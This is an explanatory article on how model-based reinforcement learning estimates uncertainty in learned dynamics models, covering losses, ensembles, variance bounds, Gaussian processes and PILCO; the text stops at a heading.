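# Uncertainty in learned dynamics models for reinforcement learning: dropout, ensembles, anchored ensembles and Gaussian processes

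## What a dynamics model predicts, and two ways it can be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and uses those predictions to choose its actions. Planning with a learned model can greatly reduce the amount of real trial and error, which matters if every trial takes time and wears out a robot. But the agent may act on a wrong prediction, so much research goes into models that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

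At each time step the agent is in a state, which for a simulated walking robot might be a list of joint angles and velocities. It takes an action, such as applying a set of motor torques, then receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The state, action and next state make up one transition. The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many papers discount the return, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. A policy is a rule that picks actions from states. The dynamics model takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability distribution over it. "World model" is a looser term for much the same thing. In model-based reinforcement learning it often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, according to *World Models* (Zidan,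 Pan and colleagues, 2026).

### The loop, and how planning works inside it

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) describe a simple version of the basic loop in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*. The agent first acts at random, stores the transitions, and fits a neural network to them. It then plans with the network, acts on the plan, adds the new transitions to the store, and periodically refits the network. Nagabandi and colleagues gave the agent the reward function, so it only had to learn the dynamics, and a new task needs a new reward function but no new model.

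Adding the new data also brings the dataset closer to the states that the controller now visits. A robot that moves at random rarely runs, so a model fitted only to random movements has little data on running when the plans become good enough to produce it.

The planning step usually takes the form of model predictive control. At time *t* the agent looks for the *H* actions that maximise the predicted reward

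$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad \hat s_t = s_t, \qquad \hat s_{t+k+1} = \hat s_{t+k} + \hat f(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}),$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned model and the hats mark imagined states. It then executes only the first action, observes where it has really ended up, throws the rest of the plan away and plans again. Replanning from the true state stops errors from piling up over a whole episode, which is why the scheme gets by with a mediocre model. It does not remove the errors inside a single plan, though, and those still influence the first action.

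The crudest way to find the best *H* actions is random shooting. The agent draws many action sequences at random, runs each one through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, drew 500 sequences of 20 steps, so a single network makes 10,000 predictions for every real action. They liked the method because its success depends heavily on the model's accuracy, which made return a reasonable measure for comparing models. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) still uses it for a similar reason, which is that the dynamics model is the only learned part of the planner. With many action dimensions or a long horizon, random draws may miss the good sequences. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using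 Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, switched to the cross-entropy method, which draws new sequences close to earlier ones that scored well.

### Why the model predicts a change

The network's output in the formula above is added to the current state, so the training target is the difference $s_{t+1} - s_t$ rather than the next state. Suppose a joint moves from 1.000 to 1.002 radians in one short time step. A network trained to predict the next state could copy its input and be wrong by only about 0.2 per cent, despite having learned nothing about what the action did. When the target is the difference, the equivalent prediction is 0 instead of 0.002, an error of 100 per cent. Nagabandi and colleagues also rescale the targets by their standard deviation, so that small changes still count in the loss. A longer time step would make the changes bigger, but the dynamics within each step would be more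 complicated to learn.

A second reason to predict changes comes from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. Far from any data, their mean prediction returns to a default, normally zero. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, point out that a model of next states therefore predicts zero as the state after an unfamiliar one, while a model of changes predicts that the state will stay the same, which is a much less extreme guess. Arcieri and colleagues trained every model they compared to predict changes, and note that this strongly reduces the variance of performance for neural networks too.

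### Why planners find the errors

A model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner, because the planner searches for high predicted reward and so favours plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 500 candidate plans would all earn exactly 10, and the model's estimates are unbiased, scattering around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted return of about 13, because the search picks the largest overestimate. When the plans differ in quality, a bad plan with a large overestimate can rank above a good plan with a small one. Errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so the search tends to favour plans that lead into poorly known regions.

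Researchers call this model exploitation. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a case from a simulated task in which a robot arm handles a cube. The model predicted that certain grasps that missed the cube would still attach it to the arm. A better search would not have helped, because the search was already working correctly. The last step of the loop did help. The agent ran the failing plans, stored what happened, and retrained both the model and the planner, and its score on the harder setting rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent. This fix requires the agent to fail first, because the failures supply the training data.

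*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, improving the model generally does not eliminate the problem. It calls a model exploitable if some policy is better than another under the model but worse in the real environment. On any reasonably rich set of policies, a model is exploitable unless it orders all the policies exactly as the environment does, or all the policies are equally good under the model or in the environment. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

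That is less alarming than it sounds, because the backwards pair may differ by a hair. The same paper therefore asks when one can rule out reversals larger than some tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to the same set of next states. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε on both sides as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

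$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With ε = 1 (one step's worth of maximum reward) and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the model is four times worse (δ = 0.04), the horizon drops to 6. The theorem does not apply directly to robots because they have continuous states, but it quantifies what practitioners already believed, that plans should be shorter when the model is worse.

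Exploitation is not always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, using three training seeds with ten episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. The comparison covered only one task, and the model was apparently accurate, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

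In the bad cases, the agent gets no warning before it acts. Many dynamics functions can fit the same handful of transitions. Deisenroth and colleagues argue that picking just one has severe consequences, because long-term predictions often leave the range of the data, where the chosen function is essentially arbitrary, and nothing in its output distinguishes these predictions from the good ones.

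### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain about the next state for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, including sensor noise. For example, a foot sometimes slips on loose gravel, and more steps on gravel won't remove that randomness. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. If a robot has never walked on ice, its model is uncertain about what will happen there, but some practice on ice would reduce that uncertainty.

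Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that bears on model exploitation and the kind worth seeking out when the agent explores. Chua and colleagues warn that an exploring agent that seeks high total variance may keep returning to a part of the environment that is merely noisy, where there is nothing to learn. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference on a toy problem with 750 noisy points from a curve. The points were dense in three places and sparse in between, and the noise varied along the curve. Epistemic uncertainty was high where the points were sparse, but total uncertainty failed to pick out those regions.

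To separate the parts, they use the law of total variance. Take *M* plausible models, each of which gives a mean prediction $\mu_i$ and a learned variance $\sigma_i^2$ (its own estimate of the noise) for the same state and action. Then

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average learned variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

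where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between the models, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five models predict how far a joint will move, with means of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 1.0. Two of the means differ from it by 0.1, so the variance of the means, which measures the models' disagreement, is (0.01 + 0.01)/5 = 0.004. If the average learned variance is 0.02, the total variance is 0.024. Most of that is noise, so more data would hardly reduce it.

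In an unfamiliar state, the same five models might predict 0.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.9. Their average is 1.1, so a planner that used only the average would not detect anything unusual. But the squared deviations are 0.81, 0.09, 0.16, 0 and 0.64, so the disagreement is 1.70/5 = 0.34, 85 times what it was before. If the noise term stayed at 0.02, the total would be 0.36, but Chua and colleagues caution that a network's learned variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

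### Where the plausible models come from

The formula requires plausible models, and Bayesian statistics provides a definition of "plausible". A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability of the observed data under that setting, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

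For example, a model might have a single weight, the distance a cart moves per unit of push, which is either 1 or 2 with equal prior probability. The agent pushes once, and the noisy result is three times as probable under 1 as under 2, so the posterior is 0.75 for 1 and 0.25 for 2. A second result that also favors 1 by three to one moves the posterior to 0.9 and 0.1. The epistemic term, which is the variance of the predicted distance for a unit push, falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 and then to 0.09, while the noise in each push stays the same.

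Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a nonlinear network with thousands of weights. Gaussian processes avoid it by putting the prior on functions, while Monte Carlo dropout (with its variant concrete dropout), ensembles of separately trained networks and anchored ensembles approximate draws from the posterior with less computation. Even a perfect posterior spreads probability only over functions that the model can represent. If the true dynamics are not among them, all the draws may agree and still be wrong.

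### Three questions about a model

"Good uncertainty" in a dynamics model covers at least three properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it helps the agent earn return. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a model's likelihood, the usual training target, need not correlate with how well the controller performs. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), describes such missing correlations as frequent. For example, a model may be wrong only in states the agent never visits. A high return also doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are good, since averaging five networks can improve the mean prediction even if the algorithm ignores their disagreement.

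The agent learns the prediction error only after taking a step, so a useful uncertainty estimate should indicate beforehand how large that error is likely to be. For some purposes, the estimate only has to rank states correctly. Disagreements of 0.34 and 0.004 can put two states in the right order even if both figures are ten times too small, but a robot that halts whenever disagreement passes a fixed threshold needs the size to be right as well. How well uncertainty tracks error can also change over a rollout, which is a sequence of imagined states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict in a compressed space learned from images. Disagreement was informative about the error in single steps, but over long rollouts it could shrink while the imagined states moved further from the truth.

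Disagreement is often high in unfamiliar states, but it also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. Depeweg and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 random transitions from a small simulated system in which an agent that crosses one edge of a square is sent back to the opposite side. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, next to the edge, where the dynamics are harder to learn. Disagreement can also stay low when the dynamics change. If a motor weakens after training, a robot in a familiar pose may get five predictions that agree closely and are all wrong, because the networks learned from data collected before the motor weakened. The first sign of trouble is then the prediction error once the robot has moved.

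## Squared error, Gaussian likelihood and learned noise

A neural dynamics model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the data. Most of these models use a loss based on either squared error or a Gaussian likelihood, and only the Gaussian likelihood lets the network learn a noise level. In their comparison, Arcieri and colleagues used squared error for the single deterministic network and the deterministic ensemble. For the anchored ensemble, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from random draws from the prior. They trained the concrete dropout network with the Gaussian likelihood.

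### Squared error is a likelihood with the noise fixed

Let *x* stand for a state and action, *y* for the observed change in one state variable, and μ(*x*) for the network's prediction of that change. Over *N* transitions, the squared-error loss is

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n-\mu(x_n)\big)^2 .$$

Now suppose that *y* follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ². The negative log-likelihood of one transition is

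$$-\log p(y\mid x) = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

If σ² is a constant chosen in advance, the last two terms don't depend on the weights, and the first is squared error times a constant. The same weights therefore minimise both losses. Setting σ² to 1 or to 0.0001 gives the same best-fitting mean, so training with squared error doesn't make the network estimate how noisy the environment is.

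Chua and colleagues note that squared error can be read as a Gaussian with variance 1, but that a planner should not use this variance. If it did, it would add noise to every predicted state, even with infinite data from a noiseless environment. An engineer could instead estimate a constant variance from the average squared error after training, but it would be the same for a foot on loose gravel as for a foot on concrete.

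### Letting the network output the variance

The usual remedy is a second output, σ²(*x*), which can differ from input to input. Statisticians call noise of this kind heteroscedastic. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{het}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_n-\mu(x_n))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_n)} + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x_n)\right].$$

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. Take a transition with an error of 2, so that its squared error is 4. The loss is 2.00 with a variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4, and 1.51 with a variance of 16. The best of these is the variance that equals the squared error, and this holds in general. Hold the mean fixed, average over the outcomes that can follow the same *x*, and set the derivative with respect to σ² to zero:

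$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu(x))^2\mid x]}{2\sigma^4} + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\mid x\big].$$

If *f*(*x*) is the true average change, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f(x)-\mu(x))^2}_{\text{the model's own misfit}} .$$

For a state with many variables, the network usually predicts a separate variance for each, and the loss sums the terms for all the variables. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, train an ensemble with this likelihood and interpret the learned covariance as the irreducible randomness of the environment. This interpretation is standard, but the split above shows that it is correct only where the predicted mean is also correct.

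### What the variance learns when there is no noise

Many simulators in this field are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The noise term is then zero, and any variance the network learns comes from errors in its own predictions.

Learned variance can reveal errors that arise because a model is too simple. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 5,000 noiseless points from the curve *y* = *x* + sin(4*x*) + sin(13*x*). The smaller networks could not fit all the wiggles, but within the training range their learned variance was high where their errors were high. The variance across dropout passes or ensemble members did not reliably reveal those errors, because networks that are all too simple can learn the same wrong curve.

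The same paper tested 20 networks with only four hidden units each on Acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that swings from a bar. As training went on, the learned variance became a better guide to squared error and the ensemble's disagreement became a worse one. Their sum correlated most strongly with squared error throughout training. Abbas and colleagues deliberately made the networks unusually small, so the effect may be weaker in a large model. Even so, "aleatoric" is a poor name for the learned variance in these tasks, because it reflects error that a bigger network could remove, even though more data wouldn't.

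The choice of training target can also inflate the learned variance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, studied Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that trains a policy partly on transitions generated by a probabilistic ensemble. The learned variance was much higher on a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up than on a walking task where MBPO works well. When they rescaled the targets and had the networks predict the next state directly, the variance fell sharply and the policy improved.

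This goes against the usual advice to predict changes, though part of the fall in variance may only reflect a change of units. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 1 radian and its change per step has a standard deviation of 0.01. If each target is rescaled to unit variance, an error of 0.005 radians becomes a squared error of 0.25 when the model predicts the change and 0.000025 when it predicts the next state. The improvement in returns, which held over three seeds on the humanoid task, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those units.

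A large network can have the opposite problem. The variance is learned from errors on the training data, which vanish if the network memorises those data. If an error is exactly zero, the loss falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. The learned variance is then far too small for new transitions, even in a noisy environment.

### Why badly fitted regions can stay badly fitted

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and for one transition the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is

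$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{het}}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)} .$$

An error of 1 gives a gradient of 10 if the learned variance is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the variance is 10, so the high-variance point has a hundred times less influence on the predicted mean. This is sensible if that point really is noisy. If it is just hard to fit, the small gradient does little to improve the prediction there, so the error stays large and keeps the variance high.

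In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, the fit was still poor after 10 million.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the gaps between the line and the curve. Errors above and below the line balanced, so the gradient did little to bend it. When one part of the curve began to fit, the predicted variance there shrank, which gave those points more weight and the rest less. In effect, training sampled each point in the poorly fitted region with a probability of about 10<sup>−5</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−3</sup> under equal weighting.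 The true curve still minimises the loss, so the failure comes from how gradient descent searches for it.

For a dynamics model, the poorly fitted points may matter most. In ObjectSlide, one of the paper's datasets, the model predicts how an object will move along a line when an agent acts. The likelihood-trained network fitted the easy transitions very closely but largely failed to fit a group of hard ones, which were the non-trivial physical interactions. A planner needs accurate predictions of these interactions if its task is to move the object.

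#### The beta-weighted loss

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each point's loss by a power of its learned variance:

$$L_{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}(x_n)\big\rfloor\left[\frac{(y_n-\mu(x_n))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_n)} + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x_n)\right].$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean that training treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients. Without them, the network could lower the loss by changing the weight. With β = 1, for example, the squared-error term would no longer depend on the variance, and the best variance would be the same number at every input.

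With the brackets, the gradient on the mean is (μ(*x*) − *y*)/σ<sup>2−2β</sup>(*x*). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At β = 0.5 the error is divided by the standard deviation, so the hundredfold gap in the example above shrinks to tenfold. The best variance at each input is still the expected squared error.

The paper tested these losses on ObjectSlide and on a harder task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data and the log-likelihood, for which higher is better. Each figure is a mean over five seeds.

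| Loss | ObjectSlide error | ObjectSlide log-likelihood | Pick-and-place error | Pick-and-place log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |

On these tasks, β = 0.5 was as accurate as squared error and also gave a usable variance. But on 12 standard regression datasets, squared error was the most accurate loss or statistically tied with the best every time, while the same was true of β = 0.5 on only seven. Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, gave better likelihoods than the β-weighted loss on both dynamics tasks, but larger errors.

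Later papers mostly test the idea outside reinforcement learning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found similar calibration on five regression datasets for the ordinary likelihood, the β-weighted version and a "faithful" loss, which trains the mean with squared error and the variance with the likelihood. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that the faithful loss substantially reduced errors in the mean on a toy problem without harming the uncertainty estimates.

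*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β = 1 and a variant of the faithful loss on networks that infer the hidden parameters of a simulation, and the networks remained overconfident with both. Reweighting the data points does not solve the memorisation problem, because the variance is still fitted to errors on the data that trained the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) instead estimates the variance after training, from the network's internal representations.

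Training with the ordinary likelihood does not always make the predicted mean less accurate. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which fits functions from particle physics, it was more accurate than squared error on noiseless data. A reparametrised version meant to make training more stable did worst. The case for β = 0.5 in dynamics models therefore rests mainly on the two tasks in the original paper. It is easy to try and worth trying, especially if the data mix smooth motion with contacts, but one should compare the error in the mean with that of a network trained with squared error.

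### Arbitrary variance far from the data

The loss is a sum over the training inputs only. Two networks that give the same means and variances at those inputs therefore have the same loss, even if their variances differ enormously elsewhere. Chua and colleagues found that the learned variance in unfamiliar states sometimes collapsed towards zero or grew towards infinity. A collapsed variance makes an unreliable prediction look certain, and an enormous one can produce simulated states far outside the physically possible range.

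Their remedy limits the output to a range. The network outputs a raw log-variance ℓ, and the code passes it through two steps:

$$\ell' = \ell_{\max} - \operatorname{softplus}(\ell_{\max}-\ell), \qquad \ell'' = \ell_{\min} + \operatorname{softplus}(\ell'-\ell_{\min}),$$

where softplus(*z*) = log(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>). The variance is then e<sup>ℓ″</sup>. Softplus is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. The first step therefore leaves ordinary values almost unchanged but flattens out just below the upper limit, and the second does the same at the lower limit.

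*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) uses this method with limits of −10 and 4 in one of its environments. A raw value of 0 becomes −0.02, so the variance is about 0.98 instead of 1. A raw value of 20 would mean a variance of 485 million, but the first step lowers it to 4, a variance of about 55. A raw value of −30 passes through the first step unchanged, and the second raises it to −10, a variance of about 0.000045.

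Vlastelica and colleagues keep the variance limits fixed, whereas Chua and colleagues learn them. Chua and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss that pushes the upper limit down and the lower limit up, so that both stay close to the range of variances found on the training data. During training, the lower limit also stops the variance from falling towards zero on transitions that the network fits perfectly.

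Bounding the log-variance prevents the most extreme values, but it doesn't make the variance informative in unfamiliar states. Bounds of −10 and 4 still let the variance range over a factor of about 1.2 million, and nothing in the loss pushes it towards the upper bound where data are missing.

The effect of the bounds also depends on the loss. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the released code of a dynamics model for a four-legged robot, whose variance output is bounded in this way. The code uses the squared error of a sample from the predicted Gaussian instead of the likelihood. The expected value of this loss is (μ − *y*)² + σ², which is smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the environment is. The code also ties the upper limit to the lower one in a way that cancels the penalty's upward push on the lower limit.

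The model's creators took its low learned variance as a sign that the environment was nearly noiseless. Singh tested that explanation by training the same kind of output on synthetic data whose known noise level varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the sampled squared error, the learned noise was about 22 times too small and almost constant. With the Gaussian likelihood, its typical level was about right, but it varied at most 3.7-fold. The mistake seems rare. Of ten public repositories with this kind of bounded output, Singh found one that uses the sampled loss, and only as an option.

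Other recent work changes the training objective. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) trains on predictions several steps ahead, because a planner uses the model that way. It scores these predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed outcome.

### What a single network leaves out

A single network with a learned variance can represent aleatoric uncertainty, including noise that changes from state to state. Where the network has data, the learned variance also covers errors that the network is too simple to remove. The network cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, because it is only one of the functions that fit the data. In the formula for total variance, *M* = 1, so the variance of the means is zero everywhere.

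Suppose a robot takes the same action from the same pose 10 times in one dataset and 10,000 times in another, and the outcomes scatter around the predicted mean by the same amount in both. The best learned variance is the same for both datasets, even though the standard error of the average outcome, from scatter alone, is about 32 times as large with 10 trials as with 10,000. The network has no output that represents this difference in how precisely the data determine the mean.

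## Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) averages over all the functions that could have produced the data instead of picking one, so its variance depends on whether it was trained on 10 trials or 10,000. For any state and action, one formula gives the mean of those functions and another gives their variance, which is the epistemic uncertainty. The modeller has to specify beforehand how strongly the function's values at different inputs are related, and the accuracy of the variance depends on that assumption.

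### Kernels and the posterior

In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel define the process. The kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the covariance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′). Here *x* is a state and action, and *f*(*x*) is the true average change in one state variable. If the covariance is high, an observation at *x* also reduces the uncertainty about *f*(*x*′).

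The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance σ<sub>*f*</sub>² sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the output can change much. When the input has several dimensions, each usually gets its own length scale, and a dimension with a very long length scale has almost no effect on the prediction. This kernel depends only on the difference between the two inputs, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006) call stationary in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The assumed smoothness is therefore the same everywhere in the state space.

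Suppose the agent has *N* transitions, and each observed change *y<sub>n</sub>* is *f*(*x<sub>n</sub>*) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ<sub>*n*</sub>². Let *K* be the *N* × *N* matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and let *k*<sub>∗</sub> be the list of covariances between the training inputs and a new input *x*<sub>∗</sub>. The posterior mean and variance of the function at *x*<sub>∗</sub> are

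$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed changes. The variance is its prior value minus the second term, which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the function at *x*<sub>∗</sub>.

### One observation, worked by hand

In an example with one input dimension, the length scale and signal variance are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The agent makes one observation, a change of 1 at *x* = 0. The matrix *K* + σ<sub>*n*</sub>²*I* is then the number 1.01, so the mean is *k*<sub>∗</sub>/1.01 and the variance is 1 − *k*<sub>∗</sub>²/1.01.

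| New input | Covariance with the observation | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Almost no uncertainty remains at the observation. One length scale away, the variance is nearly two thirds of its prior value, and by three length scales the model has returned to its prior, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The kernel determines this variance everywhere, so even far from the data it is not arbitrary, unlike a network's learned variance.

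Repeating the trial at 0 reduces the variance mainly near 0. After 10 trials the variance at 0 is about 0.001, and after 10,000 it is about 0.000001. At 1 the variance only drops from 0.64 to 0.63, and no number of further trials at 0 would reduce it much more.

The formula for the variance does not include the observed change, as the textbook's chapter *Regression* points out. The variance at 0 would be 0.01 whether the agent saw a change of 1 or of 50. If a motor weakens and a familiar action produces a surprising result, adding that transition to the data lowers the GP's variance at that input, unless the agent also refits the kernel.

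### Training by marginal likelihood

Once the kernel is fixed, the two formulas give the posterior directly, without gradient descent. Training consists of choosing the hyperparameters, which are the length scales, the signal variance and the noise variance. The usual method is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the data averaged over all the functions in the prior:

$$\log p(y\mid X) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y}_{\text{data fit}} \; \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12 \log |K+\sigma_n^2 I|}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

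The data-fit term is very negative when the observed changes conflict with the covariances the kernel implies. The complexity term penalises a large determinant, which arises when the kernel lets the function's values vary independently. The last term is a constant.

Two observations at different inputs illustrate the trade-off. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a very short length scale makes the two values independent, while a very long one makes them practically equal. The complexity term is about 0 for the short length scale and +2.0 for the long one. If both observed changes are 1, the data-fit terms are −1.0 for the short length scale and −0.5 for the long one, so the sum of the two terms is higher for the long length scale (1.5 versus −1.0). If the changes are 1 and −1, the long length scale's data-fit term falls to −100, and the sum is higher for the short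 one (−1.0 versus −98).

*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) shows a GP that could fit its data almost exactly with a short length scale, but the marginal likelihood favours a longer one. A neural network's loss has no such penalty for memorising the data unless the designer adds one. A GP also has far fewer quantities to fit than a network, which has thousands of weights. With four state variables and one action, the GP for each output has five length scales and two variances, so four outputs need 28 hyperparameters.

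### Noise and several state variables

The posterior variance *v*(*x*<sub>∗</sub>) covers only the uncertainty about the function. The predictive variance for the next observed change also includes the noise variance σ<sub>*n*</sub>². In the worked example, this total is 0.02 at *x*<sub>∗</sub> = 0, half of it noise, and 1.01 at *x*<sub>∗</sub> = 3, nearly all of it epistemic.

The standard GP model has one noise level for each output, so the predicted noise is the same on gravel as on concrete. Extended GPs let the noise vary with the input, but they usually no longer have the simple formulas. A network with a learned variance is more flexible in this respect.

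When the state has several variables, a separate GP is usually trained for each, with its own length scales and noise level. Each GP takes the full state and action as input. For a known input, the GPs' predictions are independent, so the model does not capture any correlation between errors in, say, position and velocity.

### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used this model in *PILCO* ("probabilistic inference for learning control") to learn control from very little data. The algorithm first applies random actions and fits one GP per state variable to the resulting changes in state. It then predicts the distribution of states that the current policy would produce, using an approximation called moment matching to carry the uncertainty from step to step. It uses these predictions to compute the expected cost and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and follows the gradient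 until the policy stops improving. It runs the policy on the real system only after this optimization, for one trial, then adds the new data and refits the GPs.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of experience. Other methods that had learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as long. In a realistic simulation of a unicycle with 12 state variables, PILCO needed about 20 trials, or roughly 30 seconds of experience, and the learned policy succeeded in about 93 per cent of 1,000 test runs.

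The GP's uncertainty also guides exploration in PILCO, because the cost function is near 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. Suppose the cost has a width of 0.25 metres and the predicted position is 1 metre from the target. The expected cost is 0.999 if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1 metres, but only 0.91 if it is 0.5 metres, because the state is more likely to turn out to be near the target. Minimising expected cost therefore favours uncertain plans when the predicted position is far from the target. When the predicted position is exactly on target, the same two standard deviations give expected costs of 0.07 and 0.55, so the more certain plan is better.

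In a later simulated test, Deisenroth and colleagues kept the GP's mean prediction but discarded its variance. The success rate on the cart task fell from 94.52 per cent to zero. The random starting data contained no states near the target, so without the variance the planner relied on arbitrary extrapolations. The predicted states then stayed far from the target, where the gradient of the cost function vanishes.

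This is unusually clean evidence that uncertainty can improve control, because the mean predictions came from the same kind of model in both versions. The effect is probably as large as it is partly because PILCO relies on gradients. Removing the variance might have done less harm to a planner that samples many action sequences and replans at every step.

Deisenroth and colleagues also taught a $370 robot arm to stack foam blocks, using only a depth camera to track the block's position. The learned noise had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.0 centimetres, slightly more than they expected from the camera alone. It was largest in the vertical direction, in which the arm moved jerkily. A single noise level per output was adequate here, although it combined camera error, delays and play in the motors.

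### Where the model breaks down

#### Cost

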